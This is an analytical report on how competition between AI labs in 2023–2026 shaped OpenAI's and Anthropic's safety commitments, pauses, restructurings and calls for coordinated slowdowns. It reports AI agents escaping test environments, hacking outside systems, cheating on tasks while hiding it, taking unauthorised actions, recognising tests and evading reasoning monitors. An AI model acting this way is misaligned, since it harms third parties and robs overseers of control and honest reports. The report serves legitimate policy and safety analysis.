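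On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft offered to hire any staff who wanted to leave, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The evidence is incomplete for the common view that this was a victory of profit over caution. The new board hired a law firm to investigate, and by OpenAI's account the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about safety or the pace of development. The employees' motives are hard to separate, because many admired Altman and the dismissal also endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

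Whatever their reasons for dismissing Altman, the directors could not keep him out against the wishes of the staff and the largest investor, Microsoft. Competition gave the staff much of their leverage, because Microsoft was ready to hire all of them the following week. If the directors had dismissed Altman over a dangerous model, the same people could have built it elsewhere.

### The 2025 restructuring

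Late in 2024 OpenAI announced $6.6 billion in new investment. According to Fortune (2026), the money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more traditional company, with no cap on shareholders' profits. OpenAI first proposed that the non-profit give up control. It dropped that plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, and carried out a different one that October.

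OpenAI removed the profit caps. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the shares in a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The foundation kept the power to appoint and remove those directors. The attorneys general obtained conditions that require the directors to consider only the mission in decisions about safety and security, and that allow a committee of the foundation to stop a release.

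The foundation therefore still has the formal power to overrule the pursuit of profit, and public officials preserved much of that power. But nearly the same people sat on both boards when the new structure began, and they knew what had happened to the directors who defied the staff and Microsoft in 2023.

Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, argues in Fortune that OpenAI has chosen to forgo safety for profit. He cites the removal of the word "safely" from its mission statement, which in earlier tax filings described AI that "safely benefits humanity". The change is weak evidence, because the 2018 charter also stated the mission without that word. The terms of the $6.6 billion investment are better evidence of what investors could demand.

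Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that he wanted the damages to go to a charitable trust and wanted a court to unwind the for-profit structure. In May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The judge agreed and dismissed the case.

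The jurors never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026), so the verdict does not clear the company of that charge. Musk said he would appeal. According to The Decoder (2026), OpenAI's lawyers argued that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. They also called the lawsuit an attempt to hurt a competitor, since Musk had started a rival AI company a year and a half before filing it.

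### If a rival drops its safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out when a model is safe enough to build and release. The April 2025 version covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "High" capability in an area such as hacking needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. A group of senior staff recommends what to do, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

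OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its own requirements if a rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. The adjustment must be in the same area as the rival's system. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

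Suppose a rival's model already helps anyone write malicious software. A criminal whom OpenAI turns away can use that model instead, so OpenAI's strictness prevents little harm. It may also drive away honest customers who work in computer security, and their money would help the less careful company build its next model. A company under pressure might quietly drop an absolute rule, so a rule with a stated exception may last longer.

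Critics expect the exception to make the rule ineffective. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute as saying that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, concluded that competitive pressure governs its decisions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the new version no longer required safety tests of some customised models, but he welcomed the update, which he said "wasn't strictly required".

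The clause would not by itself produce a full race to the bottom. If safeguards could be scored out of 10, and OpenAI stood at 8 and a rival at 3, the clause would let OpenAI fall to just above 3. A rival with the same clause could not lower its score, because its safeguards would already be weaker than OpenAI's. OpenAI could still lose most of its margin, and a third lab with no such rule could lead both to weaken their safeguards further. But no such score exists, and OpenAI itself would decide whose safeguards were better.

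The condition about overall risk gives less protection than it seems to. If five developers relax their safeguards and each adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster, each can honestly call its contribution small, but together they add five points.

The clause also makes sense for misuse, where a criminal needs only one model that will comply, but much less for a model that might escape its test environment and attack other computers on its own. In that case, a rival's badly contained model does not make OpenAI's any safer. OpenAI distinguishes between these two dangers elsewhere in the framework, but the clause on rivals covers both.

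### Stopping work in 2026

In the summer of 2026 the danger came from OpenAI's own models. The table lists what the company stopped or postponed.

| Date | What OpenAI stopped or postponed | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| July | Frontier models in its research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | Its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems |
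| 7 August | Internal work on Astra, an upcoming model, that fell short of stricter security rules | It could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability |
| Announced 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run | It needed to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring |
| 12 September | A sale of shares to the public in 2026 | It had too much safety work to do |
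| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful results, but it can also teach the model to cheat to get the reward. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". At the time, its largest planned training run was still on hold while smaller runs tested the safeguards.

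OpenAI also introduced automatic monitoring of its models' tool use. If the system finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts several teams at once, and they are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it watches. On a fixed budget, monitoring everything would leave about 83 per cent of the computing power for the work itself.

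Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the August slowdown. Read strictly, the framework may have required more, because under the 2025 version OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model with Critical hacking ability until it has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI paused much of the work on Astra but continued the work that met its new security standard. This was not clearly a breach, since OpenAI had not confirmed that Astra was Critical and was writing stricter standards at the time. But OpenAI decided for itself how dangerous the model was and which safeguards were enough.

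On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, the kind of structured argument from evidence that the aviation and nuclear power industries already use.

New rules followed in November. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and the company's strongest models keep testing the barriers. A central system can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

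These rules deal with the fault that caused the September pause, but they do not limit how capable the next model may be or how soon OpenAI may finish it.

### Revenue and a new release

The pauses did not keep OpenAI from the frontier for long. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Within seven weeks of the end of the second pause, the research group Epoch AI reported that the model roughly tied with Anthropic's best. In OpenAI's own tests, the model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some of them it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

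The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, though the company describes itself as "rapidly growing". The flat revenue should not be attributed to the pauses, because OpenAI kept selling its existing models while it stopped training new ones, and Anthropic was competing for the same customers. The figure does show how much pressure OpenAI was under when it decided how long to wait.

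*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes the same pressure across the industry. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and the leading labs will have to outpace their competitors to earn that money back. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion.

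### Was this restraint?

OpenAI gave up research time and computing power, but it has not published what either was worth. The delay was short. In Gan's scenario of three racing labs, delaying all three by 11 days would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to about 74 per cent. Repairing faulty containment could matter more than the extra days, but Gan's model does not measure the value of repairs.

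Postponing the share sale looks like a larger sacrifice. IBTimes UK's *Jury Throws Out Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit in Under Two Hours* reported in May that OpenAI aimed to sell shares in the last quarter of 2026 at a valuation of $1 trillion. On a charitable reading, Altman turned down a lot of money to keep shareholders from interfering with safety work. A sceptic would reply that OpenAI only postponed the sale, and that a company whose losses exceed its revenue has other reasons to wait.

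No regulator is known to have ordered the pauses. But OpenAI's agents had already broken into other companies' systems, and a repeat could have led to lawsuits, lost customers or a new law. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, suggests that publicly putting safety ahead of growth may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. Existing law also had some influence. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its safety practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union.

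Even a selfish company would want to contain a model that can break into computers, since OpenAI's own systems could be targets. Chemical companies likewise had a selfish reason to prevent accidents, but less reason to cut pollution. A model that was safe for OpenAI and profitable to sell but dangerous to the public would be a better test of the company's concern for outsiders. The clause on rivals covers a similar case, and it lets OpenAI relax its safeguards.

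Rivals do not seem to have matched the pauses. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says that stopping training and evaluation weakened the company's competitive position, which implies that at least some competitors kept working. Stopping anyway counts in OpenAI's favour, because a lab in a pure prisoner's dilemma would not have done so. However, 11 days is too short to show what OpenAI would do if it were falling badly behind. The statement also calls for every developer to prove that its safeguards work before passing agreed levels of capability, but it leaves the first level undefined. This proposal would suit a lab in either game, as would Anthropic's statement in June that it would slow down if others did.

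Outsiders could check very little of this. OpenAI decided when to stop, judged whether the repairs were good enough and wrote the public accounts of both pauses. In its August post, it did not say whether the foundation's safety committee, which has the power to stop a release, had played any part. It said it intended to involve outside organisations as its approach developed. An embedded evaluator could have confirmed that training stopped on 20 September and examined the evidence for starting again on 1 October.

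## Anthropic's safety commitments under competition

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, began working with embedded evaluators in autumn 2026. Dario Amodei and several colleagues had left OpenAI to found the company. They believed that a careful developer could succeed commercially and make its competitors more careful too, which Amodei calls a "race to the top."

### How a race to the top should work

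In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. He writes that Anthropic's answer is to make safety "something on which AI companies compete". The September essay called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX welcomed it. A sequel published on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), explains how this competition is supposed to work.

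Much of Anthropic's influence on its rivals comes through hiring. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. Rivals can also adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and its published analyses of risk help the public supervise the industry. Amodei compares these effects with Adam Smith's invisible hand, the idea that people who pursue their own interests in a market can benefit others without meaning to.

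The theory therefore works even if the rivals are selfish. In the games from the first section, a lab that attracts better engineers by being careful loses less when it delays alone, so it needs less trust in its rival before it will delay.

But recruits and customers can reward only what they can see. They can compare companies' published policies, but they can't tell how thoroughly each company tested its latest model. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the hiring effect but also worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice they care little about, which would lead Anthropic's rivals to overestimate how much it matters to recruits.

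Amodei's evidence is his own experience of hiring. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's safety policy, but *Two Anthropics* points out that similar policies at rival labs don't prove that Anthropic caused them. The companies also faced the same pressure from regulators. A practice that no government had asked for would be a better test of Anthropic's influence, especially if rivals adopted it soon after recruits began to mention it.

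Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. A leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds that a company that isn't leading can still raise others' standards, though to a lesser extent. Mowshowitz, who believes Anthropic's standards are far too low for superintelligence, draws on both admissions to argue that raising rivals to those standards isn't worth making them hurry, and that Anthropic could exert some of the same influence from second place.

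Amodei replies in general terms that Anthropic has made many mistakes but its record supports the strategy. He also thinks the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". Someone who agrees will worry less about the extra speed than someone who thinks nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe.

In a comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, a reader defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If Anthropic thinks that fast development has an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic does it and a 60 per cent chance when anyone else does, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. But a rival that trusts itself more than it trusts Anthropic can make the same calculation. Both will then race, even though at least one of them is wrong about which is safer.

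### What became of the promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, was at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

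Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay a release whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for a model's level. It planned to test a model each time the model's effective computing power, which also counts improvements in training methods, grew fourfold. It designed the tests with a sixfold safety margin, so a model that barely passed could grow fourfold before the next test and still be below the danger point. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

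The policy allowed no general exception for competition. Anthropic wrote that its models could not acceptably be dangerous just because other companies' models were. The company could imagine loosening the rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

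Anthropic kept the promise in the next revisions of the policy but made the policy more flexible. In October 2024 it extended the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had left too little time to improve the tests. The May 2025 version allowed Anthropic to protect a level 3 model with temporary measures if they gave the same assurance as the full standard. Anthropic still promised to pause training any equally capable model until the full security standard was in place.

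The same update narrowed the level 3 standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic argued that misuse was more likely to come from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards than from an employee stealing it. Eight days after the update, Anthropic applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the general promise to pause. The version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from the measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that some of these measures were Anthropic's commitments in the old policy.

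Anthropic said it withdrew the promise because the danger depends on what every developer does. It argued that if it paused while others went on, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Gan's model gives this argument some support, since one lab's promise to go slowly achieved only about a quarter of what the same limit on all three labs would. But Anthropic also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before competition had made it hard to keep.

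Under the new policy, Anthropic promises a delay in only two situations, both involving what it calls a highly capable model. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if it comes with a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is probably due to help from AI. Anthropic also promises to try to match a competitor's better safeguard, however capable its own models are. The last row of the table describes the case that these specific promises don't cover.

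| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly has a significant lead | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it keeps the lead |
| All relevant competitors clearly have strong safeguards | To delay until its own are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
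| The race is close and a competitor is careless | No delay, though it "would strongly consider pausing" |

In the second row, Anthropic behaves like the conditional cooperators in the Zurich experiment, but it promises more than most of them gave, since they preferred to contribute slightly less than the others. The last row covers the most dangerous kind of race in Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which evenly matched teams drop all their precautions. It also covers many cases where Anthropic is uncertain about its competitors, because the promises to delay require clear or strong evidence about them, which Anthropic expects it will often lack.

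Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy had also warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, so the change was less sudden than it looked. But those versions generally required a pause, while the current one requires it only in special cases. OpenAI's 2025 framework was stricter on this point, since it still required a halt for the most dangerous models, with an exception if rivals were careless.

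Anthropic's founders created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to protect the company's mission from commercial pressure. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and the founders designed the trust to choose a majority of the directors. The board must consult the trust about changes to the safety policy but doesn't need its consent. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. The trust has not had to defend its powers in an open conflict, as OpenAI's board did in 2023.

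### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

In the same week of February 2026, Anthropic held to another commitment despite the consequences. It wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million. The label could also cost Anthropic business with other military suppliers, so the full loss is hard to estimate. Within hours, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

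The courts have disagreed about the case, partly because the government used two different laws. A federal court in California issued an injunction in March, and in August it ruled that one of the designations was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other designation, two to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

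The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. If other governments reason the same way, a developer that keeps control over how customers use its models could lose contracts to one that doesn't.

Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that it will sometimes lose money for a principle, although $200 million is only about 0.25 per cent of what it raised from investors in November. The refusal may also have helped the company recruit. But the refusal limits what one customer may do with Claude. It doesn't slow the race, because a lab could turn down every weapons contract and still build more capable models as fast as it can.

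### A delay, a release and a share sale

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic took several steps to improve its safeguards or slow down, and it also had two of its greatest commercial successes.

| Date | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Summer | Paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks and moved staff to security work |
| September | Committed itself to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals |
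| 9 November | Released Claude Fable 5.2 |
| 19 November | Made its stock market debut after raising $81 billion |
| 30 November | Announced that it had delayed its next model by at least six weeks and would test a 14-day waiting period |

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the summer pause followed two incidents, including one in which the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. The models involved were running without their normal cyber safeguards as part of a test, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026). Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, and gave pretraining researchers safeguard and security work. Product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it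 could return to its previous work.

The delay announced in November affects pretraining, the first and broadest stage of a model's training. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted better alignment and security than it had at the time, so it moved the start from November to January. In particular, it wanted to protect the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy the model. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

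*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. The wait concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better models. Anthropic calls it an experiment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

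Anthropic made these announcements from a strong position. Three weeks earlier, Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests, beating OpenAI's previous record of 169. Five points represent roughly four months of progress at the recent average rate of about 14 points a year. But OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly caught up by 17 November, so Anthropic no longer had a clear lead when Amodei announced the delay.

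ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes the $81 billion share offering as the largest on record. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Shares can rise for many reasons, but investors do not seem to have regarded the delay as a serious loss.

### How much time the steps buy

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. The estimate is the middle value from a range of simulated futures, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low.

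Amodei is counting the weeks by which Anthropic postpones one training run, while Lifland is asking when AI will become dangerous. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and its staff can still improve existing models and find better ways to train the next one.

Lifland expects more from the waiting period, provided Anthropic keeps to it the whole time AI is taking over AI research. The estimates concern two milestones: an AI as good as the best human AI researchers, which would fully automate AI research, and an AI that could automate nearly all white-collar work.

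| Step | Delay to the first milestone | Delay to the second milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| A 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants the law to require | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

A simplified calculation shows how a series of short waits can matter more than one long delay. Suppose each new model makes research faster by a factor of *g*, and the developer waits *W* days before using it. In those *W* days researchers do work that the new model would have let them finish in *W*/*g* days, so the wait costs

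*W*(1 − 1/*g*) days.

If each model makes research 20 per cent faster, waiting 14 days to use it sets research back by about 2.3 days. The waits for six such models would add up to a two-week setback, and the waits for twelve would add up to four weeks. If a model doubled the speed of research, one 14-day wait would set research back by a week, so the waiting period slows development more as AI takes over more of the research. A six-week delay to a model that would speed up research by 6 per cent sets it back by only about 2.4 days. This calculation uses invented numbers, and Lifland's simulations are much more detailed.

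Lifland's estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. Anthropic's rule covers only models that advance the frontier, and Anthropic will have to decide which ones do. If it released many small improvements and counted none of them as advancing the frontier, the rule would delay very little. If only Anthropic waits, a rival could reach either milestone first.

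Lifland thinks even the 60- to 90-day wait is too short. In Lifland's view, making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and the best course would be to pause AI research as soon as possible while seeking an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they couldn't.

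### The tests that OpenAI faced

Anthropic has not published the cost of its delay. If all three labs in Gan's scenario delayed by six full weeks, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 72 per cent. If Lifland is right and the real delay is no more than three days, the chance would fall by only about 0.2 percentage points. Anthropic also stopped less work than OpenAI, which halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Anthropic postponed one training run and continued its research. If that research keeps the company almost on schedule, the delay will reduce its long-term lead only slightly, although the company may lose some sales.

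OpenAI and Anthropic differed more clearly over their share sales. OpenAI postponed its sale in September, citing safety work, but Anthropic went ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published that month, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) had predicted that Anthropic would not delay. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to commercial ambition, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

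In his essay of 30 November, Amodei does not address that charge directly, but he says Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks this is true of only some decisions, and that in some cases circumstances left the company no choice. Selling shares could also help Anthropic be careful, because $81 billion would pay for a long pause. But the money could equally buy computing power, and the company now has public shareholders who may object to a pause.

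The November delay was more voluntary than any of OpenAI's pauses if, as Amodei says, no incident prompted it. Anthropic's summer pause deserves less credit, since it followed unauthorised actions by its own model. Politics may have influenced the November delay. Lotz notes that power in Washington was about to change hands and that calls for new restrictions were growing. But Amodei asked for a law that would let the government block both releases and training, and a company hoping to avoid a law would not normally propose one.

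Anthropic has a mixed record of keeping safety commitments that its rivals do not match. In February it dropped its promise to pause because it thought its rivals might not pause too. It has kept its limits on military use for more than nine months, at some cost. It has also delayed its next model even though OpenAI has caught up, which counts in its favour, but in early December the delay still had about a month to run. The waiting period has no announced end date, and Anthropic can drop it at any time.

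Outsiders can check more at Anthropic than they could at OpenAI during its pauses. Researchers from METR examined internal data, interviewed staff, and reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. The finding was awkward for a company whose chief executive was calling for a slower pace, although investors may have welcomed it.

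It also comes close to meeting one of the conditions for a highly capable model, but that condition concerns AI capabilities as a whole, and METR measured only one kind of task. Anthropic decides for itself whether the condition is met, and it revised the definition in July.

Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent. He points out that bank supervisors work inside banks because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. If the AI industry's own funders pay evaluators as much as Anthropic pays its engineers, the evaluators will depend on those funders. If evaluators earn a fifth as much, they will end up applying for jobs at Anthropic. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

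Karpf is less fair when he writes that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. In the essay Karpf was criticising, Amodei had already called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies. In the November essay he went further and proposed mandatory tests by government agencies or organisations they license. Until such a law exists, Anthropic's evaluators have no regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to back them, so if pretraining started before January, they could report it but not stop it.

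## The 2026 call to slow down and the White House accord

About six and a half weeks before Amodei's first essay on pacing, employees of rival AI companies jointly asked for help with slowing down. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they ask the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development, meaning the use of AI to do AI research. They write that the leading companies think they may be close to automating this research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They add that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

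*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) names some of the people who had signed the letter when it appeared on 28 July, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. The signatories wanted a way to slow AI development to be ready in case the world needed it, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Building one takes time, since a limit on training, for instance, would require a way to check how much computing power each company was using.

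Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI risked little by signing, since both companies officially endorsed the letter. But even a low-risk statement can be useful. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the letter helps to establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. With common knowledge, each person agrees and also knows that the others agree. A lab in an assurance game needs this kind of information about its rivals before it will wait. Schulman also wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

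### Nine hours in September

In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. According to Berkowitz, Amodei's rivals responded quickly.

| Time (US Eastern) | Who | What he wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A 3,800-word essay calling for slower development |
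| About 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, SpaceX | "Dario is right" |
| 12:30 p.m. | Sam Altman, OpenAI | He agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" |
| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "The direction is correct", though the details "need working through" |

Musk's support surprised the industry, though he had also signed the March 2023 open letter calling for labs to pause for six months. Less than four months later, he announced his own AI company, xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

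None of the three replies included a speed or a date. Amodei had been somewhat more specific. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he wanted frontier companies to admit embedded evaluators and then, with the government's help, agree on common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Altman called admitting evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do it too.

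Public support should make each lab more confident that the others will wait, but four labs need more confidence in one another than two do. In the assurance game from the first section, a lab waited only if it thought its single rival was more than two-thirds likely to wait. Suppose instead that it has three rivals, the payoffs stay the same, and any one rival going ahead would spoil the benefit of waiting. If the rivals decide independently, the lab needs about 87 per cent confidence in each of them, because 0.874³ is about two thirds. With five rivals it needs about 92 per cent. A few friendly posts are unlikely to create that much trust between companies that have feuded for years.

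### Alarm, politics and advantage

The companies had good reason to be alarmed. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, points to the summer's attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a closed environment to cheat on their tasks and concealed what they were doing. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research published a report on the attack, so OpenAI is not the only source of evidence. Anthropic had also just reported that users in several unnamed countries had tried to use Claude for research that could help build biological weapons.

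OpenAI's leaders do not seem to have shared this alarm for long. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report of 29 September that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Fear of harsher laws is another explanation for the endorsements, which came 52 days before the midterm elections. Berkowitz reports that members of Congress were begging the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to keep the House in session and act on AI, while Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), published in May, cites sources at top AI companies who said they were cooperating with the White House, and it gives avoiding "more draconian steps" as a reason. This is unusually direct evidence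 of a motive, although the sources are anonymous and were discussing an earlier agreement. Politics explains the timing of the September statements better than their content, because Hassabis and Amodei had both said in January that they would favour slowing down if their competitors did.

Critics suspected that the large companies wanted rules that would hurt smaller ones. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. A legally required audit costing $20 million a year, for example, would take 0.04 per cent of OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion, but a fifth of the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. A speed limit that applied only to the most capable models would instead hold back the leaders and let smaller companies catch up. The charge of capture is therefore more plausible against expensive licensing rules than against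 the slowdown itself.

Warnings can also serve as advertising. In Axios' *AI+ Government*, one commentator says that the labs are raising alarms for good reasons but also have economic incentives to "trumpet their capabilities". The same posts could have come from a company with all of these motives or only one.

### A dare from David Sacks

Late that Saturday night, David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own, before any law required it. If they refused, he wrote, everyone would know that their appeal had been "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

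Slowing down alone is stronger evidence that a lab is sincere than refusing to is evidence that it is insincere. In an assurance game, even a sincere lab will not slow down alone unless it trusts its rivals. Suppose an observer thinks a lab is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and expects a sincere lab to slow down alone 20 per cent of the time and an insincere one 5 per cent of the time. If the lab slows down, the observer should become 80 per cent confident that it is sincere. If it doesn't, the observer's confidence should fall only from 50 to about 46 per cent. Sacks was therefore wrong that a refusal would settle whether a lab is sincere.

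Both companies eventually did part of what he asked. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models eight days later, but only after one of them had gained internet access. Anthropic announced in November that it had delayed its next model.

### Why a joint slowdown is difficult

Martin thinks the companies see their position as a prisoner's dilemma, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But a company that would slow down with that assurance is in an assurance game, so reliable information about its rivals could be enough for it to do so.

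But financial markets put pressure on the companies not to slow down. Martin notes that both were preparing to sell shares at valuations of more than $1 trillion, and that AI shares fell in the days after the endorsements. Forecasts put American investment in AI at up to 2.5 per cent of national income in 2027, so a slowdown could affect many people who own no AI shares. A government that fears a recession therefore also has a reason to oppose a slowdown.

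The White House also opposed a coordinated slowdown, partly to keep the American lead over China. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in late September the vice president said the administration preferred to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. That left the companies to reach any agreement on speed by themselves, and such an agreement could break the law.

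### What competition law allows

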